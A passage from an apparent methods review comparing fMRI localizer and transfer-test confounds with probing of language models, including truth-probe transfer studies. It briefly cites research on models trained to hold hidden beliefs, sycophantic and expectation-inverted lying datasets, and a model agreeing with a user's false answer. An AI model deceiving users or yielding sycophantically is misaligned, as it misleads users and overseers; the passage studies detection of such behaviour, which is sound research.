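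Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, tested 52 people on three to five of six versions of the language localizer. In two versions people only pressed a button. In the others they had to recognise a word from anywhere in the sentence, recognise its last word, answer a question about its content, or judge whether the content was positive or negative. Regions from two runs of the same version overlapped by 0.59 on average, which serves as the baseline, and regions from different versions overlapped by 0.50. Changing the task therefore reduced the overlap by 0.09, far less than the 0.50 alone would suggest. Regions from two different people doing the same version overlapped by only 0.13.

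Language regions responded more strongly to sentences than to nonwords in all six versions of the localizer, but their response also depended on the task. It was stronger when people had to answer a question about a sentence's meaning or judge its sentiment. Any task beyond a button press also engaged the multiple demand network, a separate set of areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. From patterns in the language regions, a classifier identified which of three tasks people were doing with about 40% accuracy, where chance is 33%. In three of the six versions, sentences and nonwords did not have the same task, so differences between the responses to them may partly reflect the task.

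Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues changed the localizer much more in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025). Twenty people watched videos of faces, scenes, bodies, objects or letter strings while answering questions about unrelated stories, sums or nonsense speech they were hearing. The researchers then defined each region with either the new localizer or a standard one and measured its response in both. On average, the regions preferred their own category just as strongly whichever localizer had defined them. For some regions, however, the strength of the preference depended on which localizer was used to measure it. There was also a strong interaction between the defining and the measuring localizer (p < 10⁻¹¹), most likely because a region looks more selective in the localizer that defined it.

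The later data support Saxe and colleagues about where to measure, because a localizer finds much the same voxels when the task changes, at least for the regions and tasks in these two studies. The data also support Friston and Henson about the size of the response, because the task changes it and a separate localizer can't show by how much. Gao and colleagues could establish that the preference for sentences is stable only because they varied both the task and the stimuli, at least in part as a factorial design requires.

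A localizer can also find the same voxels every time even if those voxels respond to something other than the intended concept. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, generated images for 260 visual concepts and edited them to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the picture. For faces, an edit might replace a human face with an animal's. Of the regions that responded most strongly to a concept, over 70% failed to respond specifically to it. This figure depends largely on a model's predicted responses, because nobody had been scanned while looking at the edited images. The test was also strict, because it compared each image with whichever of its edits activated the voxel most. Still, the result shows how easily a strong response can come from the background, the pose or other objects in the scene.

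### Canonical template tracking

Averaging over a region discards the pattern across its voxels, which may differ between two pictures that produce the same average. *Canonical template tracking* (Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that estimates such patterns in a localizer task and looks for them in a target task. Its example is an experiment by Wimber and colleagues. People learned to associate each word with two pictures. In the scanner they saw the word and had to recall only one picture, which made them worse at remembering the other. Wimber and colleagues wanted to know what happened to both memories during recall. Ordinary decoding couldn't be used for this, because one scan might contain the patterns for both pictures at different strengths and so has no single correct label.

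The researcher first designs a localizer that evokes the content of interest in the right format. For visual memories, people look at the pictures during this task. Wimber and colleagues used an n-back task with all the pictures from their experiment. The choice of task matters too, because if people only sort pictures into living and non-living things, the templates may capture those two categories better than they capture individual pictures.

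Next, the researcher estimates a template for each picture. In fMRI, researchers usually do this with a regression that models each voxel's signal over time as a weighted sum of the responses expected from each condition. The weights for one picture, across all the voxels in a region, form its template. Palenciano and colleagues recommend estimating each condition once over many trials, because this is more stable than a single-trial estimate. The researcher extracts patterns from the target task in a similar way, using the same voxels.

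The templates then have to be compared with the target patterns. The simplest measure is a correlation across voxels, which ignores the overall strength of the response. When several templates resemble each other, a regression can estimate how much each contributes on its own:

x = β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + e

where x is the target pattern, t₁ and t₂ are two templates, and e is what they leave unexplained. A classifier trained on the localizer data is another option. Its accuracy indicates whether the patterns generalise as a group, but it doesn't by itself reveal how strongly each picture is active.

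None of these measures is meaningful without a baseline. Suppose the templates for a cat and a dog share a component g, which reflects looking at any picture, and the cat template adds its own component a while the dog template adds b. Suppose also that the three components are uncorrelated across voxels and that g has four times the variance of a or b. If someone looks at the screen and recalls neither animal, the target pattern is g, which correlates at 0.89 with both templates. If they recall the cat, the pattern is g + a, which correlates at 1 with the cat template and 0.80 with the dog template, although it contains nothing specific to dogs.

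The difference between the two correlations is 0 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so it reflects the memory and not the shared component. This comparison is still needed with regression. When the pattern is only g, regression gives both templates a weight of 0.44, and a researcher who tested each weight against zero would conclude that both memories were active.

The meaning of a difference depends on the baseline. If Wimber and colleagues had compared only the recalled picture with its competitor, a positive difference could have come from a stronger memory of the first or a weaker memory of the second. They added a baseline using templates of neutral pictures that didn't appear in the main task. They found that recall reinstated the patterns of the target pictures and suppressed those of the competitors relative to this baseline.

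The last step is to test the result statistically across participants. Noise makes any two patterns look more different than they are, so zero is not a meaningful reference point for a raw correlation or distance. Palenciano and colleagues therefore advise testing the difference from baseline, for example with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences across participants. Researchers can also shuffle the labels in the target task many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large. If they repeat the test for many brain regions or time points, they also have to correct for the number of tests.

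The method can also compare formats. González-García and colleagues asked whether the brain holds a new instruction linking a stimulus to a response in a declarative format, which describes the rule, or a procedural one, which prepares the action. In either format, instructions with the same stimulus and response should produce similar brain patterns, so measuring how similar the patterns were couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers instead ran two localizers, one for each format, with the same kind of content but different demands, and estimated templates from both. The procedural templates had the greater influence on brain patterns and performance in the main task. That conclusion depends on the two localizers being equally similar to the main task in every other respect.

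### Confounds and remedies

A shared response is a confound that is easy to overlook. If people press the left button for cats in both the localizer and the target task, the template for cats will also contain the pattern for a left button press, and a match may reflect only the movement. Palenciano and colleagues recommend a localizer that shares only the aspect under study with the target task. In an n-back task with few repeats, most trials need no response, so researchers can estimate the templates mostly from trials without movement.

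The drawback of that solution is that an n-back task requires people to hold earlier pictures in memory. Such extra processes become part of the templates and can weaken a real match. A simpler localizer would reduce them but give less control over what people attend to. A match of any kind, including an uninteresting one, is more likely when the localizer resembles the target task. A less similar localizer is a harder test, but it may miss a feature that is present.

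The component g in the example above is general task engagement, which may include attention, effort or just looking at a screen. Subtracting the same localizer's baseline template removes g only if both templates contain the same amount of it. If people find the baseline task boring, for instance, its template might contain less g, and some g would remain after the subtraction.

Unequal reliability can produce a difference where none exists. Noise in a template lowers its correlation with everything:

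observed correlation = true correlation × √(template reliability × target reliability)

where reliability is the share of a pattern's variance that isn't noise. Suppose two memories are equally active, each with a true correlation of 0.5, and the target patterns have a reliability of 0.5. A template with a reliability of 0.8 will give an observed correlation of 0.32, and one with a reliability of 0.4 will give 0.22. Subtracting one from the other doesn't help here, since it turns the difference in noise into apparent evidence for the first memory. Palenciano and colleagues suggest checking that the templates have similar ratios of signal to noise and correlate equally well with other templates from the same condition.

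Difficulty can affect both the response in the scanner and the quality of the template. If one localizer condition is harder, its template may partly reflect greater effort and so match any demanding trial in the target task. This concern is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that the multiple demand network responded more strongly in conditions where people made more errors. The remedy is to match accuracy and response times across conditions.

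Task order matters because people tire, learn from practice and become less attentive, while the scanner's signal drifts slowly. A researcher who always runs one localizer before another can mistake these changes for a difference between the templates. Palenciano and colleagues recommend varying the order across participants, or alternating blocks of the localizer and the target task. But with alternating blocks, seeing the localizer may change how people do the target task.

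The hardest case is a code that mixes content with task. Some theories of higher cognition hold that neurons respond to particular combinations, such as a certain picture under a certain rule, and that these responses can't be separated into a part for the picture and a part for the rule. A template from another task might then fail to match any activity, even though the brain contains full information about the picture. Palenciano and colleagues offer no remedy and advise against using the method to test such theories. The product of content and role vectors in the previous section is a simple version of the same problem.

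### Circular analysis and confounds that survive averaging

Saxe and colleagues described an error they called "voxel-sniffing". A researcher predicts that a region responds more to task A than to task B, searches that region for the voxel with the largest difference, and presents that voxel's response as evidence. Random noise that helped select the voxel then also counts as support for the prediction. The general error became widely known later, in 2009, when Kriegeskorte and colleagues described it as circular analysis.

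The bias can be large. If 1,000 voxels contain only independent noise, the highest value among them will average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. The same voxel will average zero in new data. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the voxels, the template and the analysis with one set of data and testing them with another. A separate localizer keeps the two sets apart unless the researcher adjusts it after seeing the results of the target task.

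The same error can occur in probing. Suppose a researcher applies probes from 32 layers and 10 token positions to 100 target examples, half of them positive, and reports the best accuracy. If the 320 probes' predictions were random and independent, the best would still score about 64%. Probes at neighbouring layers give similar predictions, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the researcher would need to test the chosen probe on fresh target examples to find out how much of the score is real.

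Todd, Nystrom and Cohen pointed out in 2013 that other confounds survive because researchers average accuracies instead of responses. Suppose half the participants find task A harder and the other half find task B harder, and that difficulty raises the response in some region by one standard deviation of the noise. The average response across the group is the same for both tasks, so a conventional analysis finds no difference. But a classifier trained separately for each person can learn which task that person finds harder. It reaches 69% accuracy in every participant, and so on average, even though the region responds only to difficulty. Varying the order of tasks across people also fails to remove order effects, because each person still has one order for the classifier to learn.

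A transfer test partly protects against this confound. If which condition a person finds harder in the localizer is unrelated to which they find harder in the target task, the classifier scores 69% in half the participants and 31% in the other half, and the average returns to 50%. But if people have stable strengths and weaknesses, so that each finds the same condition harder in both tasks, the confound carries over and the average stays at 69%. To remove it, a researcher has to match difficulty within each person or include each person's response times in the analysis.

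### Likely counterparts in language models

Most of these confounds have a plausible counterpart in probing studies. By analogy, the table lists what a researcher might look for in a language model, but a problem in brain imaging is not evidence that language models have the same problem.

| Confound in brain imaging | Likely counterpart in a language model (analogy) | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
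| Same button press in both tasks | Same answer token in both tasks, such as "Yes" for true | Change or reverse the answer words |
| General task engagement | Mean activation shared by all texts in one format | Subtract the format's mean, or compare with a baseline direction |
| Unequal template reliability | Directions fitted on different numbers of examples or on noisier labels | Refit on halves of the data and compare |
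| Difficulty | Text length, or how uncertain the model is about the answer | Match examples on length and on the model's accuracy |
| Order and drift | Token position, or the amount of text before the reading | Vary the position separately from the concept |
| Extra processes in the localizer | Instructions or worked examples that appear only in the localizer prompts | Train on several prompts |
| Codes that mix content with task | A direction for the concept that changes with the instruction | Train a new probe in the target task and compare |
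| Visual cues that accompany the concept | Topic, wording or how probable the text is | Edit the text to change only the concept |
| Circular analysis | Choosing the layer, token or threshold by its score in the target task | Choose on one set of target examples and test on another |
| Confounds that differ between people | Confounds that differ between models, each with its own probe | Control for the confound in each model separately |

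Probing researchers already use some of these checks, such as Mehrafarin and Konstas's control for token position. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted format and topic averages, which are much like g in the cat and dog example.

The analogy fails for measurement. A researcher can read every number in a model's activations without measurement noise, whereas an fMRI voxel gives a slow and noisy average over a large number of neurons. Given the same weights and text, a model computes the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences. Repeated readings of a model's activations therefore don't show the low overlap that Duncan and colleagues found between two identical fMRI runs. Probes can still vary with the examples used to train them, so the formula for reliability remains relevant, but more examples can reduce that variation without extra scanning time.

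A model with fixed weights doesn't tire or learn between separate prompts, so order matters only within a single context. A factorial design is also easy to run, because a researcher can present every labelled sentence under every instruction and measure both D₁ and D₂. This removes most of Saxe and colleagues' objection about scanning time. But exact measurements don't remove confounds in the texts, as the noiseless famous-places example showed.

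## Brain studies that train on one task and test on another

Vision researchers have long used transfer tests to study whether the brain remembers a picture by prolonging the activity that seeing it produced. In 2009, Harrison and Tong trained a classifier on brain scans of people looking at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). The classifier could then identify which grating people were holding in memory while the screen was blank. Results like this supported the view that visual areas use the same code for perception and memory. But classifiers trained on perception were usually less accurate at identifying remembered pictures than classifiers trained on memory.

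The classifier could have lost accuracy because the viewing task gave a weak signal, because the setting changed, or because the brain encodes a remembered grating differently from a seen one. In Harrison and Tong's viewing task, people identified letters in the centre of the screen and ignored a faint grating around them. In the memory task, they attended to a high-contrast grating.

When a classifier trained on one task fails on another, training a new classifier on the second task can narrow down the reason. If the new classifier succeeds, the information is present, and either its format has changed or the first task gave too little signal to train on. If the new classifier also fails, the feature may be absent or the scan too noisy, so researchers can't conclude anything about format from the failed transfer. Even when transfer succeeds, the classifier may be using a confound that both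 tasks share.

### From seeing to remembering

Xu (2025), in *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices*, made the two settings much more alike by using the same objects as remembered items and as distractors. Fourteen people saw a bike, couch, hanger or shoe for half a second and held it in memory for about 12 seconds. On most trials, 20 pictures of a different kind of object flashed up during the delay as distractors. Xu trained a classifier to distinguish between two kinds of distractor, such as bikes and hangers, while people remembered a third kind of object, such as a couch. Xu then tested it on trials where people remembered bikes or hangers and couches were the distractors. For comparison, Xu trained another classifier on remembered bikes and hangers from the same part of the trial.

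In the early visual areas V1 to V4, the classifier trained on distractors did no better than chance on remembered objects, although the one trained on memories succeeded. In object-selective areas further forward, and in the parietal areas IPS2 to IPS4, the distractor classifier beat chance but did significantly worse than the memory classifier. The gap between the two classifiers didn't differ significantly across these three groups of areas, so we can't conclude that early visual areas change their code the most.

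Xu also tested the distractor classifier on brain activity from the start of the trial, when people had just seen the target. In the visual areas, it did as well as a classifier trained on that period, so it had learned something about how these objects look, and the loss of accuracy came later, during memory. In the parietal areas, it was less accurate even at the start, which fits other evidence that parietal cortex encodes the same picture differently when it matters for the task.

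To compare areas with different overall accuracy, Xu used a ratio:

transfer ratio = (transfer accuracy − 0.5) / (within-task accuracy − 0.5)

If the memory classifier scored 70% and the distractor classifier 55%, the ratio would be 0.25. Xu cites simulations in which a difference in signal strength alone caused no drop. Those simulations don't rule out a change in how noise correlates across voxels. Such a change can also reduce transfer, even when the pattern for each object stays the same, as in the heartbeat example.

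Distraction might have altered the memories. On trials without distractors, the drop was smaller but still significant in V1, V2 and one object-selective area, and noisy in the other areas. Xu found no significant effect of distraction on the drop in the three groups of areas, but with 14 people a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

*Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* (Duan and Curtis, 2024) gives a more specific account of what the new format might be. Duan and Curtis multiplied each grating by a second pattern, called a modulator, made of either concentric rings or wedges like pie slices. The modulator leaves the orientation of the stripes unchanged but adds edges that change where early visual cortex responds most strongly. The strongest response falls along a line that is parallel to the stripes with rings and at right angles to them with wedges. Classifiers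 trained on fMRI data depend heavily on this coarse pattern of responses.

Sixteen people did two tasks with these gratings. In the viewing task they compared the contrast of two gratings, which doesn't require remembering an orientation. In the memory task they held one of three orientations in mind for 12 seconds and then reproduced it with a dial. The table shows where classifiers beat the chance level of one third in areas V1 to V3.

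| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Above chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing gratings with one modulator | Seeing gratings with the other | No |
| Remembering gratings with one modulator | Remembering gratings with the other | Yes |
| Seeing gratings with rings | Remembering gratings with either modulator | Yes |
| Seeing gratings with wedges | Remembering gratings with either modulator | No |

The memory pattern was therefore much the same for both modulators, and it resembled the pattern for seeing rings. To find out why, Duan and Curtis weighted the part of the visual field each voxel responds to by that voxel's activity late in the delay, then summed across voxels to make a map. The map showed a line at the remembered angle, whichever modulator people had seen. A computer model of V1 produced a similar map when its input was a plain line.

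Researchers who tested only rings would have found that transfer works, and could have concluded that the memory is a copy of the percept. If they had tested only wedges, they could have concluded that the memory and the percept have nothing in common in early visual cortex. Transfer from rings works because their coarse pattern happens to match the line that people remember. However, people attended to contrast in the viewing task and to orientation in the memory task, so the line might partly reflect attention instead of memory.

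### Similar geometry without a shared code

Chunharas, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy*, compared seeing and remembering without relying on transfer between the tasks. They reanalysed scans of six people who had either watched gratings for changes in contrast or remembered an orientation for 13 seconds. Within each task, they correlated the activity patterns for each pair of orientations. Researchers call this set of similarities the task's representational geometry.

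The geometry during viewing fitted a "veridical" model, in which the brain devotes more resources to horizontal and vertical lines because they are more common in natural scenes. During memory, it fitted a "categorical" model better, one in which all orientations that tilt to the same side of vertical resemble one another. The categorical model's advantage grew from early visual areas towards parietal cortex and was significant from V3 to IPS0. This gradient comes from only six people, although it also appeared when the researchers rebuilt both models from the errors that 17 other people made in recalling orientations.

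Two tasks can have the same geometry and still use unrelated codes. Suppose the patterns for horizontal and vertical are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) during viewing, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) during memory. The distance between the two patterns is √2 in both tasks, so the geometry is identical. But a classifier with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) separates the viewing patterns perfectly and gives both memory patterns a score of zero.

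Transfer can also succeed when the code differs between tasks. In V1, the patterns for seen and remembered orientations were similar enough for transfer to work, but their geometries differed. Many remembered orientations produced patterns that had shifted towards those for seen diagonals. A single accuracy score would not reveal this systematic distortion.

In the parietal areas, classifiers trained on viewing data failed on memory data. An earlier analysis of the same scans attributed this to parietal cortex storing memories in a transformed format. Chunharas and colleagues now also consider the simpler explanation that the parietal signal for orientation may have been too weak to train a useful classifier, because orientation was irrelevant to the viewing task. Xu makes a similar objection to an earlier study in which people did not attend to the viewed stimuli. In Xu's own data, where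 people attended to the targets from the start, patterns changed less between seeing and remembering in parietal cortex than in visual cortex.

### From seeing to imagining

Transfer can also depend on when researchers measure brain activity. *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception* (Dijkstra, Mostert et al., 2018) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of neural activity many times faster than fMRI tracks blood oxygen. Twenty-five people saw two pictures of faces or houses, and a cue then told them which one to imagine. Classifiers trained and tested on the same task distinguished faces from houses with a peak accuracy of about 90% for seeing, 153 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and about 60% for imagery, just over a second after the cue.

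Classifiers trained on brain activity from around 160 milliseconds, or more than 300 milliseconds, after a picture appeared could also decode imagined pictures. Those trained at 90 milliseconds failed throughout imagery, and those trained at 210 milliseconds succeeded only intermittently. A study that measured activity only at 90 milliseconds would have found no link between seeing a face and imagining one. The early activity probably reflects simple visual details that imagery doesn't reliably reproduce.

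Eye movements are a possible confound, because people look at faces and houses differently. From 316 milliseconds onwards, eye position alone predicted the category of the picture people were seeing, but it did not predict the category during imagery. Eye movements are therefore unlikely to explain the transfer.

Dijkstra and colleagues also ran the transfer test in reverse and found that classifiers trained on imagery generally transferred better than those trained on seeing. This surprised them, because the signal is much stronger during seeing. They suggest that classifiers trained on seeing rely partly on features that imagery lacks. The same could have happened in Xu's experiment, which only tested transfer from visible distractors to memories. The chance-level result in V1 to V4 is therefore good evidence that the codes differ, but weaker evidence that they share nothing.

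Training on more than one kind of input should make a decoder rely less on features that don't transfer. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people while each saw more than 8,000 photographs and captions. For each brain pattern, their decoders chose between the right scene and a wrong one, so chance was 50%. Decoders trained on captions averaged 73% accuracy on photographs, and those trained on photographs averaged 68% on captions. On imagined scenes, decoders trained on both averaged 72.5%, compared with 69.4% for those trained on photographs alone and 70.0% for those trained on captions alone. This last comparison used only three imagined scenes per person.

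Like a truth probe trained on several datasets at once, a decoder trained on both photographs and captions may combine separate features for each. To find brain areas with a shared code, Nikolaus and colleagues therefore also required decoders trained on only one kind of input to work on the other. But participants had to press a button when a caption matched the photograph before it, or a photograph matched the caption before it. This may have encouraged them to picture the captions and describe the photographs in words, so the overlap might be smaller when people read or look at pictures without this task.

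### Number across formats and tasks

*Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI* (Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues, 2020) varied both the format of the stimulus and the task. The researchers scanned 39 adults in a 7 Tesla magnetic field, which gives a clearer signal than the more common 3 Tesla. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 as dots or as digits. In one task they identified the number by pressing one of four buttons. In the other they pressed one of two buttons to show whether it was below or above 5.

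Classifiers trained on dots and tested on digits, or the reverse, had an average accuracy above the 25% chance level in both parietal lobes and the left inferior frontal gyrus. Classifiers also transferred between the two tasks in both parietal lobes and both inferior frontal gyri. In the left "number form area", a part of the temporal lobe that helps process digits, classifiers worked when trained and tested on the same format but did not transfer between dots and digits.

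Earlier studies with the same four numbers had conflicting results. Eger and colleagues found transfer between dots and digits with 10 people, but Bulthé and colleagues did not find it with 16. Wilkey and colleagues attribute the difference partly to statistical power, since their own study had more participants, a stronger scanner and more time between stimuli than the Bulthé study. If they are right, Bulthé and colleagues failed to find transfer because of noise, not because digits have a separate code.

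Button presses could also have produced transfer. In the identification task, four dots and the digit 4 required the same button, so a classifier that detected only finger movements could have transferred perfectly between formats. In the comparison task, 2 and 4 shared a button, so a classifier that relied on button presses would often mistake 4 for 2 and rarely for 6. In the left parietal lobe, the two mistakes were almost equally common (25.1% and 24.2%). In the right, the rates were 26.5% and 23.5%, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067).

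Wilkey and colleagues concede that attention may still vary with the number. Attention and button presses together could then imitate a code for number. Suppose 4 and 6 demand more attention in the comparison task because they are closer to 5. Then 4 shares a button with 2 and a level of attention with 6, but neither with 8. A classifier that detected only buttons and attention would confuse 4 equally with 2 and 6 and least with 8, as would one that detected number. The researchers analyzed these mistakes only on trials with 4 and 6. Trials with 2 would distinguish the explanations, because a classifier relying on buttons and attention should confuse 2 with 8 more than with 6, while one relying on number should confuse 2 with 6 more than with 8. Transfer between the two tasks is harder to explain by buttons and attention, because the tasks differ in their buttons and demands.

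### A fixed template for pain

The studies above train new classifiers for each experiment, but the Neurologic Pain Signature is a fixed set of weights that other researchers can apply to their own scans. Wager and colleagues introduced it in 2013 and chose the weights to predict how much pain people felt. Its score is a weighted sum over voxels, like the score θ·x of a linear probe. Researchers have since tested the same weights on many states other than pain.

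In four studies summarised in *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the strength of the signature's response distinguished bodily pain from harmless warmth, anticipated pain, remembered pain and distressing images related to social rejection. It did so in 90% to 100% of participants. The response followed reported pain more closely than it followed the physical stimulus, and the opioid painkiller remifentanil reduced it substantially. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* adds that the signature predicts pain from pressure and electric shocks as well as heat, but doesn't respond to threat cues, aversive images or watching others in pain.

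*Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* proposes that a pain marker should track the experience of pain, should not respond to experiences that aren't painful, and should generalise across kinds of pain. These tests cover all three criteria.

Research on empathy shows why the second criterion, specificity, matters. Many neuroscientists believed that feeling pain and watching someone else in pain share a neural code, because both activate the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* notes that drugs that block opioid receptors also affect responses to both. But shared patterns may reflect attention or arousal, according to *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, which cites a study where a pattern in the left anterior insula common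 to felt and observed pain also represented disgust and unfairness. A classifier that relied on this pattern could transfer from felt to observed pain without detecting anything specific to pain. The signature doesn't respond to observed pain, but that doesn't rule out a shared code, because a template fitted to felt pain can miss other features the two have in common.

Later tests support the signature's specificity but show limits to what its score means. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, scans of 165 people experiencing pain on the body's surface or in the internal organs had an average correlation of only 0.074 with the signature. But the correlation was consistent enough across people to give a very large effect size (d = 1.92). The scans' correlations with similar templates for social rejection and negative emotion were about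 a quarter and a twelfth as strong, respectively.

*Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* found that the effect of intensity on the signature's score differed between heat and pressure pain (p = 0.02). The score was highest for the most intense heat. A cut-off set using heat might therefore miss some pressure pain, even if the signature ranks painful stimuli correctly within each type.

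The signature also leaves out much of what pain involves. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that it explains little of the variation in pain when the stimulus stays the same. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, existing pain signatures failed to predict people's facial expressions during painful heat. The researchers trained a new pattern on the same kind of scan, and it predicted the expressions with little or no overlap with the existing signatures.

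Researchers now use the signature as a measuring instrument. *Nature exposure induces analgesic effects by acting on nociception-related neural processing* found that people reported less pain when they saw scenes of nature, and used the signature's lower response as evidence that nature affected the processing of the painful stimulus itself. The study compared conditions in which people were known to receive painful stimuli. Detecting pain in an arbitrary scan is much harder. Suppose one scan in ten came from someone in pain, and a cut-off flagged 90% of those scans and 10% of all others. Half of the flagged scans would then be false alarms.

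## Transfer tests of truth probes

Results on truth probes seem to conflict. Some groups report a single direction for truth that works across topics and formats, while others report a separate direction for each task. These groups often use similar models and methods, but they don't all label the same thing.

### Truth, correctness and belief

Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia. When it reads the true statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it believes the statement is false. When asked for the capital, it answers "Sydney", which is incorrect but matches its belief. If a user then insists on Melbourne and the model agrees, its answer is incorrect and also contradicts its belief.

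Marks and Tegmark labelled the truth of statements they had written. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) labelled the correctness of answers the model had written. The difference matters because a model mostly gives answers that it rates as likely, so many of its wrong answers are mistakes it doesn't detect, like "Sydney". If all its wrong answers were mistakes of this kind, a probe that tracked belief perfectly would give right and wrong answers similar scores, and its AUROC would be 0.5. To predict which answers are correct, a probe needs other information, such as signs that the model was uncertain or that the question was hard.

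Belief is harder to label than truth because there is no reference to check it against. Ying and colleagues approximated a model's belief with the answer it gives before a user offers an opinion. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

A large model can correctly identify the country of almost any well-known city, so labels for truth and for the model's belief agree on nearly all sentences about these facts. A probe trained on such sentences could be tracking either one. Harder questions separate truth from belief, but using them also changes much else about the task.

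### Affirmative and negated statements

Work before 2025 did not settle the dispute. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported the failure on negated statements described earlier. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by proposing that models represent truth along two directions instead of one.

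Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on truth, their account amounts to

x = τg + τp·h

where g is a general truth direction and h is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. The difference between true and false is proportional to g + h for affirmative statements and to g − h for negated ones. A probe with weights g + h, trained only on affirmative statements, gives a negated statement the score

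τ(g + h)·(g − h) = τ(|g|² − |h|²).

The probe transfers if g is longer than h, performs at chance if they are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if h is longer. Training on both kinds of statement cancels h and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Two dimensions were still enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for those in German.

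Poulis and colleagues measured how much each direction contributes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative city sentences in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on those sentences and had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. By layer 16, g explained more than h, whose contribution was falling, and in the middle layers the probes transferred well. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the model's processing. A researcher who studies only one layer could find that probes reverse, perform at chance or transfer well, depending on the layer.

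This complicates a comparison between models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

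However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they read each model at a single layer. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 12 and 13, close to where g and h are equally strong. A probe on the same model might have transferred on all six topics a few layers later. Larger models may still encode truth more consistently, but this experiment can't separate that effect from how far each model had processed the input by the chosen layer.

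### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on questions and answers in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes, trained on simple affirmative and negated statements, beat chance on both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model, and 55% of these answers were correct. They then kept only the 80% of answers that a probe classified as true, and 64% of those were correct. This is a useful improvement, but the filter removed only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the right ones. Random sampling also makes the test easier, because it sometimes produces answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

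Other researchers found much weaker transfer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect a model's errors and found that the probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. Azizian and colleagues tested transfer further on seven datasets, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini. Three datasets contain general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two contain arithmetic or mathematical word problems, one is about biology and one tests reading comprehension. They used a language model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

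Probes transferred among the three factual datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly. To test whether the seventh dataset's direction was a mixture of the other six, the researchers used labelled examples from that dataset to fit the best weighted sum of the six probes. The weighted sum also did worse than a new probe trained on that dataset.

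The threshold was also unreliable. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the remaining one classified an average of 34% of incorrect answers as correct, but the 80th percentile across tests was 69%. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of correct answers as correct.

Correctness probes may transfer poorly because the signs of a wrong answer vary between tasks. An obscure name might make an error likely in a trivia question, while a long chain of calculations might do so in a mathematical problem. A probe can learn either cue without tracking truth. This problem wouldn't affect probes trained on city sentences in the same way, because researchers choose which sentences are false, and the false ones needn't be harder than the true ones.

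### One transfer matrix

A transfer matrix lists the training datasets as rows and the test datasets as columns. Ying and colleagues built one with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical (such as the boiling point of water), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They added existing benchmarks and two datasets on lying. The table shows some of the cells.

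| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset | Unseen examples from the same dataset | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Types of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Types of truth | About 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | About as high as the best single-dataset probe |

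The matrix's diagonal cells, where the training and test data match, show that the activations contain the information. Each diagonal cell also shows what a probe could achieve on that test, so it is the baseline for the other cells in its column. Transfer from definitional to empirical truth is essentially complete (0.99). A confound could still explain this result, because another language model wrote the true and false claims in both sets and may have left similar traces in both.

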